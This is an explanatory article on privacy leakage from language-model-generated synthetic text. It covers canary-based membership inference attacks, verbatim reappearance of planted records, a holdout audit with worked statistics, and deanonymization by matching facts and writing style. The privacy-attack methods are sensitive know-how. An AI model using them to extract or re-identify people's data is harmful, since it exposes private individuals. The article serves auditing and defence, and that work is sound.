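C is the number of times a word or pair appears in the synthetic text, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. Adding 1 keeps the whole estimate from becoming zero when a pair never appears. The canary's score is the product of these probabilities.

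Suppose V is 10,000 and the word "in" appears 2,000 times in the synthetic reviews. If "in Millbrook" never appears, its estimated probability is 1 in 12,000. If it appears three times, the estimate is 4 in 12,000, which quadruples the score of any canary that contains the phrase.

A canary full of common phrases would score well even if nobody had planted it in the training data. To correct for this, the attacker trains four more models on similar data, two with the canary and two without. The final score is the canary's score on the target model's output, divided by its average score on the output of those four models.

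In the other attacks, the attacker finds the 25 whole synthetic texts most similar to the canary and averages their similarity to it, measured by shared words in one version and by embeddings in the other. The table gives the AUC of each attack when the canaries were ordinary records that the researchers had held back from the dataset. The last column is for an attacker who can use the fine-tuned model itself and see the probability it assigns to each word.

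| Source data | Word pairs | Shared words | Embeddings | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 | 0.911 |
| News articles | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 | 0.993 |
| Pairs of short sentences | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.892 |

For the sentence pairs, the word-pair attack reached 0.770 with another kind of canary, which the researchers gave a label that no real record had.

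An AUC of 0.74 is well above guessing, but an attacker would often be wrong about individual excerpts. When false alarms were limited to 1% of the unplanted film excerpts, the attack found about 10% of the planted ones.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that few attackers could train four more models on nearly the same data, but they argue that an audit should assume the worst case. The attacker must also already have the text of the record, so someone with only the synthetic reviews could not use this method to discover what the Millbrook mother wrote.

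A later paper, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), suggests that this second protection may be weaker than it looks. It reports that an attacker with only synthetic data can carry out strong membership inference and reconstruct a significant amount of the planted text.

### Faint traces in the synthetic text

Meeus and colleagues varied the number of copies of each canary to measure how much information is lost between the model and its output. A canary planted 16 times was about as easy to detect from the synthetic text as one planted twice was from the model, so a canary has to occur about eight times as often to be equally exposed in the text. The ratio was closer to sixteen when the attacker had to keep false alarms low. A retailer that shares synthetic reviews but keeps the fine-tuned model private therefore exposes its customers much less than one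 that shares both.

Outsiders who can send prompts to a model can run a limited check for copied text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the text a model generates. The attacker prompts the model many times with the opening of a record and measures how much of the rest appears in the outputs. The attack worked less well on more recent models such as GPT-4o.

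The traces that Meeus and colleagues detected were too faint for a reader to notice. In the film-review experiment, they compared 50-word canaries with about 685,000 words of synthetic text. On average, 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared in that text when the researchers had planted the canary, and 28.0 when they had not. For runs of four words, the figures were 4.9 and 4.1. Runs of eight words almost never appeared in either case.

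The word-pair attack beat the two similarity attacks because the generator used some of a canary's word combinations slightly more often across the whole dataset, but didn't write synthetic reviews that closely resembled the canary. Even if a retailer searched the synthetic reviews for copied sentences and found none, an attacker could sometimes tell from the dataset whose reviews the retailer had used.

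An AUC well above 0.5 in such an attack shows that particular records influenced the output, but not that a neighbour reading the synthetic reviews could learn anything about a customer. For example, if the generator uses "six foot" a little more often because one mother wrote about her daughter, it has not disclosed the daughter's height.

### Ordinary openings and unusual endings

Auditors who test a model directly usually choose canaries unlike the rest of the data, because the model has to memorise them to predict them. They measure how unusual a text is by its perplexity. A perplexity of 31 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 31 equally likely tokens. Random tokens can have a perplexity of around 100,000.

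Meeus and colleagues confirmed that canaries with higher perplexity were easier to detect from the model. As perplexity rose, detection from the synthetic text also improved at first but then declined, and it was close to guessing for the canaries with the highest perplexity. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, explains that a generator is unlikely to produce such text. Even a model that has memorised a line of gibberish perfectly is unlikely to write it when asked for a positive film review.

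The researchers therefore designed canaries that begin like real records and end strangely. A language model chooses each token based on what it has already written. If a canary begins like an ordinary film review, the model will sometimes write a similar opening by itself, which makes the memorised ending more likely to follow. The researchers kept the overall perplexity of the canaries near 31, so canaries with longer ordinary openings had shorter but stranger endings.

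| Length of ordinary opening | AUC, film reviews | AUC, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 words | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 words | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 words | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Whole text | 0.741 | 0.676 |

In both datasets, a canary with a fairly long ordinary opening and an unusual ending had the highest AUC. The advantage was small, and in the news data a ten-word ordinary opening did worse than no ordinary opening. In film reviews, the mixed canaries didn't come first when false alarms were limited to 1%. At that limit, the attack found 10.1% of the wholly ordinary excerpts and 6.9% of the canaries with a 30-word ordinary opening. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the wholly ordinary excerpts were 30 words long and the other canaries were 50.

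Personal details in reviews often follow ordinary text. A customer might write that the jeans fit well, are true to size and wash nicely, and then mention that her daughter is six foot one and can't find her length in Millbrook. A model that generates jeans reviews will write the first part many times, and each time it could continue with the second. It is less likely to reproduce a detail from a review that is odd from the first word, such as a poem about the writer's divorce, because it will write that kind of opening less often.

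This is an inference from the canaries, since Meeus and colleagues didn't measure whether personal details reappeared. Their strange endings were text that a model had generated at high randomness, and they planted many copies of each. Still, the inference suggests that a retailer shouldn't look only for its strangest reviews when deciding which customers are at risk. Atwal and colleagues' proposed test for stylistic outliers could miss the Millbrook mother, because most of what she wrote resembles everyone else's writing.

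Canaries also have to be added to the source data before training, so they can't be used to check a synthetic dataset that already exists. Amin and colleagues have since developed an audit that works without canaries.

### Canaries that reappeared word for word

Generators can reproduce longer passages if the source data repeat them often enough. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested this with hospital discharge notes in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*. They wrote five fake passages, called canaries, containing sensitive details such as names, addresses, dates of birth and email addresses, and put 100 copies of each into the training data. When they fine-tuned a small model on this data without differential privacy, three of the five canaries appeared in the synthetic notes.

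Here the leak was visible in the output, so anyone who read the right notes could have copied down an address. But the 60% rate is very uncertain because it comes from only five canaries. The true rate for similar canaries could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The 100 copies matter even more, since Ramesh and colleagues found no sign of leakage from an address they planted only once.

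Most customers don't post the same review 100 times, so the clinical test is weak evidence about a typical review. But a customer may paste the same paragraph under every shirt she buys, and a shop may show one review on the pages for several colours of the same shoe. Other people may also copy a review, as happened with the plagiarised film reviews on IMDb. A retailer can lower the risk by removing duplicates before training, but it would have to look for near-copies as well as exact ones. It should also count repeated details separately from repeated reviews, because a mother may mention her tall daughter in 30 differently worded reviews, and the generator could learn about the daughter from any of them.

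### SynEval and its membership attack

The canary experiments used film reviews, news and hospital notes. *A Multi-Faceted Evaluation Framework for Assessing Synthetic Data* (Yuan, Liu and Cheng, 2024) reports an attack on synthetic product reviews that seems far more alarming. The paper's framework, SynEval, grades synthetic reviews on how well they match real ones, how useful they are for training software, and how well they protect privacy.

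The researchers showed each of three models 50 real Amazon reviews of software and asked for 300 new ones. The new reviews had the same fields as the real ones, including a product ID, a user ID and a star rating. Removing duplicates left 300 reviews from Claude 3 Opus, 292 from ChatGPT 3.5 and 115 from Llama 2. The researchers then ran what they describe as a membership inference attack. It succeeded 91% of the time for Claude's reviews, 90% for ChatGPT's and 83% for Llama's, which they took as a sign that the synthetic reviews were likely to leak information.

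The attack by Yuan and colleagues doesn't test membership. A membership test has to distinguish real reviews that the generator was given from real reviews that it wasn't. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on real reviews labelled as members and synthetic reviews labelled as non-members, so it learned how real reviews differ from synthetic ones. By their description, they then tested it on the remaining synthetic reviews and on real reviews from outside the member group, so the test included no members.

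Yuan and colleagues suggest that the classifier succeeded because the models reused the same product and user IDs. That would make synthetic reviews easy to spot, but it doesn't expose anyone whose review was in the prompt. The classifier had other easy clues too. The models gave almost every review zero helpful votes, and Llama marked most purchases as unverified, although most of the real ones were verified. The real reviews averaged 59 words, compared with 40 for Claude's and fewer than 20 for the other two models'.

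A high score on this test could mean the opposite of what the researchers concluded. If a generator simply reprinted the real reviews from its prompt, with their IDs, no classifier could tell its output from the originals, so the attack would do no better than guessing and the generator would appear safe. A generator that wrote obvious nonsense about imaginary products would be easy to detect, so it would appear to leak badly. The 83–91% figures show only that the synthetic reviews were easy to distinguish from real ones, not whether they were private.

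The researchers could have tested membership with the same material by taking 100 similar real reviews and showing the model a random 50. An attacker would then score all 100 against the synthetic reviews, for example by counting shared word pairs. If the 50 reviews the model saw consistently scored higher than the other 50, the output would reveal which reviews were in the prompt. The researchers would need to repeat this with many different sets of 50, since one set is too small to detect a modest leak.

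### Models trained on generated text

Developers often use synthetic reviews to train another model. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues investigated whether fine-tuning on generated text makes a model more likely to leak personal information that it learned earlier. Developers might overlook this possibility because the generated text isn't real.

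They used emails from the failed energy company Enron, which are part of the original training data of a family of open models called Pythia. The experiment had three steps:

1. They gave the opening parts of 2,220 Enron emails to the largest Pythia model, which continued each one.
2. They fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results.
3. They asked each model for people's email addresses, before and after fine-tuning. Each prompt contained five names with their addresses, followed by a sixth name alone.

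An extraction counted as successful if the model's answer scored at least 80 for similarity to the real address. The researchers tried four prompt formats with each model, and the table gives each model's highest count. The test data contained 1,000 records.

| Model size (parameters) | Addresses before fine-tuning | Addresses after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 36 | 52 | 44% |
| 1.4 billion | 41 | 53 | 29% |
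| 2.8 billion | 48 | 58 | 21% |

All three models leaked more addresses after fine-tuning on generated text, with increases of between 1 and 1.6 percentage points. Akkus and colleagues report a relative increase of over 20% in their abstract, which fits the table, but over 50% in their introduction, which is more than these counts show. They also chose the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, to find the settings that leaked most. Because the counts are so small, chance could account for part of the increase.

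It is also unclear why the counts rose. Akkus and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the generated emails made the models more likely to reproduce real emails they had memorized. The generated text contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses in the same format as real email headers, so fine-tuning could have made the models more likely to output similar pairs they had memorized.

The models may instead have become better at guessing email addresses. Companies usually build addresses from names in a regular pattern, and the scoring rule accepts near misses. In one example from the paper, the fine-tuned model answered jdoe@wellenergy.com when the real address was jdoe13@wellenergy.com. A model that had learned the company's domain and its pattern of first initial plus surname could produce that answer without having memorized the person's address.

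A further test supports this second explanation, although the researchers present it as confirmation of their findings. They repeated the attack on OPT, a Meta model whose original training data, by their account, included no Enron emails. The attack's success rate also rose with some prompt formats. OPT couldn't have recalled the addresses from its original training data, so it must have guessed them or learned them during fine-tuning.

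Some could have come from the fine-tuning text, which included the real openings of the emails along with the generated continuations. The generator was itself a Pythia model trained on the Enron emails, so it may have written real addresses into the continuations. As the researchers describe the data, the 1,000 records in the test were among the 2,220 whose openings they used. The experiment therefore shows that generated text can carry a privacy risk to the next model, but it didn't test wholly invented text.

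In a second experiment, the researchers had Llama 3 write legal questions and answers, using examples they had based on real court opinions. They fine-tuned Pythia models on Llama 3's output, then tried to infer which court opinions had been in the models' original training data. For one model, they report in the abstract that this attack's AUC rose by more than 40%, but in the introduction they give the increase as 20%.

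Akkus and colleagues didn't test reviews, but a retailer could have the same problem. Suppose it fine-tunes a model on synthetic jeans reviews, and the model's original training data included the Millbrook mother's forum post about her daughter. Training on the synthetic reviews might make the model more likely to repeat her post, even though none of them mentions her. Searching the reviews wouldn't reveal this, so the retailer would also have to test the fine-tuned model.

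## The audit that separates copied details from coincidental ones

Some matches between synthetic text and real people are coincidences. One way to estimate how many is to look for matches with people whose data the generator never received. In their audit, Amin and colleagues compare these with matches to people whose data it did receive, much as a drug trial compares a control group with a treatment group.

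### Splitting the data

The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor tosses a coin for each record in the real data, which puts about half of the records in a "used" group and holds the rest back.
2. The generator produces synthetic text from the used half only.
3. Software extracts features, such as phone numbers, from all the real records. The auditor keeps those that are rare in the two halves taken together, usually meaning that they occur in just one record.
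4. Software looks for each rare feature in the synthetic text, and the auditor counts how many of the matches come from each half.

A match with a record in the held-back half must be a phantom disclosure, because the generator was never given that record. The coin tosses make the halves alike, so coincidental matches should be about as common in both. If the used half has many more matches than the held-back half, the generator has probably copied something.

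Amin and colleagues tried three kinds of feature: personal identifiers, which they found with a Google scanner; runs of 11 to 20 words; and unusual records. To find the unusual records, they turned each record into an embedding and kept the 5% that were furthest from their ten nearest neighbours. They then measured how close each of these was to the most similar synthetic text.

The auditor needs only the synthetic text and the two halves of the real data, so the audit also works on text from a commercial model that outsiders can't inspect. Unlike the canary attack by Meeus and colleagues, it requires no planted records or extra models.

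### Why people outside the source data turn up

Amin and colleagues give three possible causes of phantom disclosures. One is generalisation, in which the generator learns a pattern, such as a common area code, from the used half, and the pattern also fits people in the other half.

Another cause is a tendency the generator had before it was given any of the data. A language model already writes American phone numbers with ten digits, and it may give the children it invents certain names and ages more often than others.

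The third is contamination, where the base model's original training data included the held-back records. This is hard to rule out for public text such as tweets or product reviews.

The auditor doesn't have to work out which cause produced a given match, because all three should affect both halves equally. But coincidences make small leaks harder to detect. Ten extra matches from the used half are obvious if the unused half has two matches but easy to miss if it has 2,000.

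### A worked example with job postings

For one test, Amin and colleagues used LinkedIn job postings from 2023 and 2024. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each posting in the used half, and told it not to repeat exact sentences or include personal information. The scanner had found about 33,000 identifiers that each occurred in only one of the original postings. Of these, 121 appeared in the rewritten text, 116 from the used half and 5 from the unused half.

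If the rewrites had not depended on the source data, each match would have been equally likely to come from either half, so about 60 should have come from the used half. To allow for luck, the researchers calculate a lower bound on the underlying share of matches that come from the used half:

lower bound = (T − √(½ × Σdᵢ² × ln(1/α))) / m

Here T is the number of matches from the used half, m is the total number of matches, and dᵢ is the number of matches in record i. The chance of a false alarm is at most α, which the researchers set at 5%. A lower bound above 0.5 is evidence that the generator copied from the used half.

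Suppose that the 121 identifiers came from 121 different postings. Then every dᵢ is 1, their squares add up to 121, and the square root is about 13.5:

(116 − 13.5) / 121 ≈ 0.847

The published figure is slightly lower, at 0.836, which implies that some postings contained more than one of the matched identifiers. To produce that figure, the squares of the number of matches in each posting must add up to about 147, as they would if, for example, 13 postings had two matches each and 95 had one. The formula subtracts more when two identifiers share a posting because a single coin toss decides which half both go into, so they provide less evidence than two identifiers from separate postings.

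Both figures are far above 0.5. By the researchers' formula, the probability of a result this lopsided without any copying is less than one in a billion billion.

The bound also translates into the ε of differential privacy. With equal halves, a generator that satisfies the guarantee can draw at most this share of its matches from the used half, on average:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 the limit is 73%. A share of 83.6% requires an ε of at least 1.63, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rewriting didn't meet the standard for any smaller ε. A second version of the test counts people instead of matches. It flags every record that has a match and checks how many of them came from the used half. For the job postings, this version raised the minimum ε to 2.30.

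The leak was real but small. About 0.7% of the rare identifiers in the used half survived (116 of roughly 16,500). Many were probably contact details that employers had published on purpose. Leaking a customer's email address from a private complaint would be more serious.

### When one person supplies most of the matches

The auditor can't simply compare the two totals, as a test on New York Times reader comments shows. After Gemini rewrote the comments, 1,368 rare runs of words reappeared, and 1,358 of them (over 99%) came from the used half. But the lower bound was only 0.308, so there was no significant leak in the test.

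The explanation seems to be that nearly all the matches came from a few comments. The researchers counted every run of 11 to 20 words, including overlapping runs, so one copied passage of 20 words counts as 55 matches and one of 85 words counts as 705. The published bound implies that the 1,368 matches carried about as much evidence as three coin tosses all coming up heads, which happens one time in eight.

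Gemini probably copied those passages, since long runs of identical words rarely occur by chance. But a few copied comments aren't enough to show that the generator copies in general, and the test is designed to avoid that overstatement. An auditor who cares about each customer should still read the matched passages, because even one copied comment could harm the person who wrote it.

### Estimating the excess in financial documents

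Amin and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on half of a collection of financial documents and had it write 100,000 new ones. The scanner found 763 matching identifiers, 492 from the half used for fine-tuning and 271 from the unused half.

All 271 matches with the unused half are phantoms. The used half should have produced about 271 coincidences too, which leaves an excess of

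492 − 271 = 221

matches that the use of the data can explain. Allowing for chance, the excess could be anywhere from about 150 to 290.

The reported share of phantoms, more than a third (here 271 of 763 matches, or 36%), counts only the coincidental matches in the unused half. Adding the similar number hidden among the used half's matches brings the estimate to 542, or 71% of all matches. An operator who treated every match as a leak would overstate the number of leaks more than threefold.

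The calculation gives the size of the excess but doesn't show which details were copied. If a customer in the used half complains that her account number appeared in the synthetic documents, the auditor can tell her only that about 45% of such matches (221 of 492) probably resulted from using the data.

Coincidences may also be less common in real financial records. These documents were fictitious, and software often generates predictable identifiers, such as phone numbers that contain 555, which a language model may well generate without copying them.

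### Results by generation method

Two more of the datasets come from *PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025). For the first, Selvam and Ghosh invented 9,674 people and had an OpenAI model write 384,789 online posts and articles by or about them. The second, Panorama+, contains these people's profiles, with details such as their driving licence numbers and parents' names.

The table shows the identifier matches for each method of generation. "Private fine-tuning" means fine-tuning with differential privacy, at ε = 10.

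| Method | Source data | Used half | Unused half | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Job postings | 116 | 5 | 0.836 |
| Rewriting | Panorama | 37 | 2 | 0.743 |
| Rewriting | Finance | 17 | 14 | 0.315 |
| Rewriting | Panorama+ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | Finance | 492 | 271 | 0.590 |
| Fine-tuning | Panorama+ | 356 | 230 | 0.556 |
| Fine-tuning | Panorama | 39 | 16 | 0.544 |
| Private fine-tuning | Finance | 15 | 11 | 0.302 |
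| Private fine-tuning | Panorama | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Private fine-tuning | Panorama+ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting produced few matches, but in two of the four datasets nearly all of them came from the half of the data that was used. Gemini sometimes kept an identifier despite the instruction to leave out personal information. Ordinary fine-tuning produced significantly more matches from the used half than from the unused half in all three datasets, along with many more coincidental matches.

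With private fine-tuning, the few remaining matches were statistically indistinguishable from coincidence, and so were the long runs of words. In the finance data, 7,269 of these runs came from the used half and 6,424 from the unused half, with a lower bound of 0.458. At ε = 10, the formal guarantee would have allowed a much worse result, with nearly every match coming from the used half.

Private fine-tuning also reduced coincidental matches. In the finance data, matches with the unused half fell from 271 to 11. The private model may have learned less about what identifiers in these documents look like, which would make its output safer but perhaps less realistic.

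The published results for long runs of words after ordinary fine-tuning are inconsistent. In the finance data, 11,942 of 20,491 matches (58%) came from the used half, but the reported lower bound is 83%. A lower bound can't exceed the share it is based on, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The Panorama figures have the same problem, with a share of 63% and a bound of 65%. The identifier results in the table are consistent and are enough to show that ordinary fine-tuning leaked.

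### Leaks without identifiers

The scanner was almost useless on informal writing. It found only 35 identifiers that occurred just once in 100,000 New York Times comments, and only 68 in 100,000 tweets. None is reported as reappearing in the rewritten versions. A retailer that relied on this scan would have concluded that the rewrites were safe.

Comparing meanings gave the opposite result. Amin and colleagues took the most unusual records from both halves and scored each by how close its embedding was to the nearest rewrite's. The table shows how well three kinds of score separated used records from unused ones.

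| Rewritten data | AUC, embeddings | AUC, runs of words | AUC, canary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times comments | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Tweets | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Job postings | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Panorama+ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Panorama | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The canary attack by Meeus and colleagues did little better than guessing on all six datasets. However, it tests for traces of planted records, so the columns don't measure quite the same thing.

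For the comments, the most confident guesses were right so often that the minimum ε was 5.28. That means at least 99.5% of the records flagged at that level came from the used half.

A rewrite is expected to resemble the one comment it is based on. In one comment, a reader asked whether FIFA would cancel football titles won by Colombian clubs with drug-cartel owners. The rewrite changed most of the wording but kept the argument, the clubs and the name of the cartel family. Anyone who knew the reader's views on Colombian football could have recognised the comment.

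The scores would probably be lower for ordinary comments, because the researchers selected the most isolated 5% of the records. When they included more common records in a related test, the difference between the halves became harder to detect in most datasets.

A close embedding also doesn't prove that any particular fact leaked. In one pair from Panorama, both texts describe a dedicated childcare worker named Richard Hunt, but they give him different birth dates and parents, the details most useful to an identity thief. Panorama is also one of the two datasets in which matching runs of words worked better than comparing embeddings, so an auditor should use both.

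One rewritten tweet contains details closer to those found in clothing reviews. Its writer is 14 kilograms over the weight limit and 8 centimetres over the height limit for a ride at Alton Towers, a British theme park, and has shoulders too wide for the harness. Amin and colleagues list the tweet as an example of leaked meaning. It contains no name, number or address that a scanner for identifiers would flag.

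### Gaps that matter for product reviews

None of the six datasets consisted of product reviews. Panorama comes closest, since 79,758 of its records (21%) are invented reviews of products, restaurants and the like. Selvam and Ghosh told the model that wrote these reviews to include personal anecdotes that reveal the writer's family status and hint at their age. But Amin and colleagues don't report separate results for the reviews.

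To test memorisation, Selvam and Ghosh fine-tuned a model on part of the review collection, gave it the openings of reviews it had seen, and counted how often it continued them almost word for word. It did so for 16% of the reviews it had seen once and 52% of those it had seen 25 times. The percentages suggest that they tested only about 25 reviews at each level. They also didn't keep half the collection out of training for comparison, so the model may have continued some reviews correctly only because they were predictable.

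The scan was also limited to the types of detail its scanner was set to detect. Users of Google's service choose these types, according to Google Cloud's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors*. A list of available detectors from Glean, a workplace-search company, includes age, gender and medical terms but not family relationships, height, weight or clothing size. Amin and colleagues give identification numbers, financial information and contact details as examples of what they scanned for. They probably didn't search for ordinary names or places, because 100,000 newspaper comments would surely contain more than 35 rare ones. Their scan of job postings and financial documents is therefore weak evidence of how often a generator copies a detail such as a daughter's height.

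The owner of the data also has to hold some of it back. Many developers already set records aside at random to test their models, and those can serve as the control group. The owner can hold back less than half, but the results are then less informative. If the job postings had been split 90 to 10, chance would have put about 109 of the 121 matches in the used group. The same lower bound of 0.836 would have been below the expected share of 0.9, so the test would not have detected copying. If a retailer passes the audit with a generator trained on half of its reviews and then trains a new one on all of them, the audit does not cover the new generator.

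An audit that finds no leak doesn't prove that the data are safe. The comments and tweets passed the identifier test but failed the embedding test. After private fine-tuning on Panorama+, the audit found too few matches to calculate an AUC, but the canary attack scored 0.56, a small but statistically significant sign of leakage.

A stronger attack may find more. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, another team at Google planted canaries in a set of emails, fine-tuned a generator on those emails, and trained a second model on the generator's output. They then checked whether the second model assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to similar ones they had left out. The second model can pick up faint traces spread across all 100,000 synthetic emails. This method was much more sensitive than counting word pairs, and the team describes a low-leakage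 result as "necessary but often insufficient" for calling a model private.

### Running the audit on reviews

A retailer could adapt the audit to reviews by changing what counts as a record and what counts as a feature.

The retailer should toss the coin for each customer, not each review. Otherwise a mother who mentions her daughter in 30 reviews would have about 15 in each half. The generator could then learn about the daughter from one half, and details it copied would look like coincidences when they matched reviews in the other. The retailer should also count rarity by customer, because a detail that occurs in 30 reviews looks common even if they all describe one child. Customers who share an address should go into the same half, since both parents may review clothes for the same child. So should customers whose reviews are copies of each other.

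The feature should be a combination of indirect identifiers that all describe one person. One example is the customer who bought an extra-large garment for an eleven-year-old who is 5'8" and weighs 110 pounds. If 6,000 customers mentioned an eleven-year-old, 40 of them mentioned one who is 5'8", and only one of those 40 bought an extra-large, the combination of age, height and size would be unique, although each detail is common on its own.

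To find such combinations, the retailer could have a language model convert every review, real or synthetic, into a short list such as "child, 11, 5'8", 110 lb, XL". Google's scanner also accepts custom word lists and patterns, so the retailer could add kinship terms and heights. But the scanner would flag "11yo" and "5'8" separately, without recording that both describe the same child. Whichever tool the retailer uses, it should process all the reviews the same way and hide which half each came from, because an error that is more common in one half could look like a leak.

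The auditor should define what counts as a match before looking at the synthetic reviews, because otherwise they could easily keep adjusting the definition until a leak appeared or disappeared. For example, the definition could round heights to the nearest inch and weights to the nearest five pounds, and treat "XL" and "extra large" as the same size. Requiring more details to match makes each match more convincing, but it also misses more copies. If weight is included, a review that copies everything except the child's weight will no longer match. Running the audit once with age, height and size and once with weight added would show how much this matters, provided that the retailer reports both results.

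Overlapping combinations of details cause the same problem as overlapping runs of words. A review with five details contains ten different sets of three, so one copied description of a child could count as ten matches. Counting each customer only once avoids this.

If each match comes from a different customer, the retailer also needs at least six matches for the lower bound to exceed 0.5, even if all of them come from the used half. With 20 matches, at least 16 must come from the used half, and with 100, at least 63. A few hundred synthetic reviews will probably contain too few rare combinations to test, so a retailer with a fine-tuned generator should produce a much larger set, as Amin and colleagues did. If the retailer rewrites existing reviews instead, the number of source reviews limits the size of the set.

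Suppose that the retailer finds 40 matches, 29 from the used half and 11 from the other. The lower bound is

(29 − √(½ × 40 × ln 20)) / 40 ≈ 0.53

which is just enough to show that the generator copied something. The estimated excess is 18, so about 18 of the 29 matching children are probably copies. To find out which, someone at the retailer would have to read each synthetic review beside the real one and look for other similarities, such as the same garment or the same complaint about the sleeves. The 11 pairs from the unused half are useful here too, because they show how similar two reviews can be by coincidence.

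## Attempts to trace synthetic text back to its author

An audit can estimate how many details a generator copied, but it can't establish whether anyone could work out whose they are. Someone trying to trace a synthetic review to a real person can use the facts in it, such as a town and a child's height, or its writing style. Researchers have tried both, though mostly on medical texts, social media posts and blogs.

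### How ordinary details narrow the candidates

A few common details can identify many people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together could identify 87% of the US population. In a set of mobile phone records, four places and times were enough to identify 95% of people.

Details in reviews combine in the same way. Suppose a synthetic review mentions an eleven-year-old in Millbrook who is 5'8" and takes a men's size 9 shoe. The table uses invented numbers for a town with 4,000 children.

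| Detail | Share of the town's children | Children left if the details are independent | Children left allowing for the links between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Millbrook | 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Is eleven | 6% | 240 | 240 |
| Is 5'8" | 5% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Takes a men's size 9 | 4% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The third column multiplies the shares, which is correct only if the details are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the others. Age, height and shoe size aren't independent. Most children who are 5'8" are teenagers. If only 1% of the eleven-year-olds are that tall, height removes far more candidates than the multiplication implies. Shoe size then removes far fewer, because perhaps half of the children that tall have feet that big. A very tall child with small feet would be easier to single out than the multiplication implies.

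An attacker who mistakenly assumed independence would be too confident of having found the right child. If a real customer wrote about this child, at least one such child exists, and the attacker needs to know whether there are others. The chance that there are none is about 62% if the average number of others is 0.5, but about 30% if it is 1.2.

The attacker also has to know which real children fit the description. A stranger is unlikely to have a list of children's heights and shoe sizes, but a neighbour may know the child by sight, and the mother may have given the same details in other reviews.

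Connecting scattered remarks like these used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues found that language models can now do much of this work cheaply, linking pseudonymous accounts to real identities or to one another. In their most successful test of this kind, the models linked 68% of accounts at a precision of 90%, while the best older method linked almost none. The researchers expect most accounts to be harder to link than those they tested, some of which belonged to people who had openly connected their profiles. The tests also used text that people had written themselves, often over a long period, whereas a single synthetic review gives an attacker much less information.

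### Matching the facts that remain

*A False Sense of Privacy* tests whether removing identifiers, or replacing the data with synthetic text, stops an attacker who already knows something about a person. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker has three facts from the person's record, reworded so that they no longer match its exact phrasing.
2. Software looks for the closest match to each fact in the released data and picks the record that matches most often.
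3. A language model checks how much of the person's original record also appears in the one the software picked.

The researchers used patient descriptions from medical exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives the share of the original information that the attack recovered.

| Treatment of the text | Patient descriptions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
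| Microsoft's tool for removing identifiers | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4o removes identifiers, then paraphrases | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4o guesses and removes personal attributes, three times | 47% | 54% |
| Synthetic text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 48% | 17% |

Microsoft's tool removed names and dates but left medical histories and habits. Using those details, the attack still picked the right patient description 79% of the time, compared with 92% for untreated text.

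Paraphrasing hid some facts better than others. After GPT-4o had removed identifiers and paraphrased the descriptions, an attacker who knew the first three facts in a record, typically the patient's age, sex and main complaint, found the right record 61% of the time. An attacker who knew the last three facts, often lab results, found it 80% of the time. A model that rewrites reviews might similarly drop a child's age but keep an odd complaint about the sleeves, which is just as useful to someone who has read the original.

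The gap between 48% and 17% for synthetic text is probably due largely to how the researchers generated it. For each patient, they gave the generator the exam question and its answer and asked for a matching description, so each synthetic description corresponded to a real one. A model that knows the answer is appendicitis will mention abdominal pain without copying the real description. The synthetic conversations were not tied to particular originals in this way.

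Some of the recovered information must be coincidental, and the study has no control group to show how much. The closest substitute is the synthetic text made with strong differential privacy (ε = 3), from which the attack still "recovered" 8% of the patient descriptions and 12% of the conversations. The 17% recovered from ordinary synthetic conversations is only five percentage points higher, which suggests a small leak. The researchers treat their figures as a minimum because a better attack could find more, but coincidental matches inflate those figures. GPT-2 is also a very old model, so the results for synthetic text may not apply to current generators.

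If the originals are online, an attacker may not need to know anything in advance. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) points out that someone can take phrases from a text with the names removed and search for them in the original collection. A phrase can also match sources outside that collection. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a review of research on artificial medical records, gives the example of a note that mentions a widely reported accident. A customer who writes that her bakery was on the local news gives readers a similar clue.

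### Recognising an influencer's posts

Removing every identifying detail may not hide an author whose writing style is recognisable. Tari and Iamnitchi (2026), in *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets*, tested this with more than 116,000 Instagram posts by 132 Dutch influencers. They set aside a sample of 1,216 posts and had three language models produce synthetic versions with two kinds of prompt. In the first, they gave the model real posts as examples and asked for new ones that matched their content and style. In the second, they told the model to rewrite the posts in the style of a famous twentieth-century author, such as Ernest Hemingway or Virginia Woolf.

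The attacker was a classifier trained on the influencers' other posts. It identified the right author for 81% of real posts outside its training data. The table shows its accuracy on the synthetic posts.

| Model | Examples | Literary author |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 22.2% |

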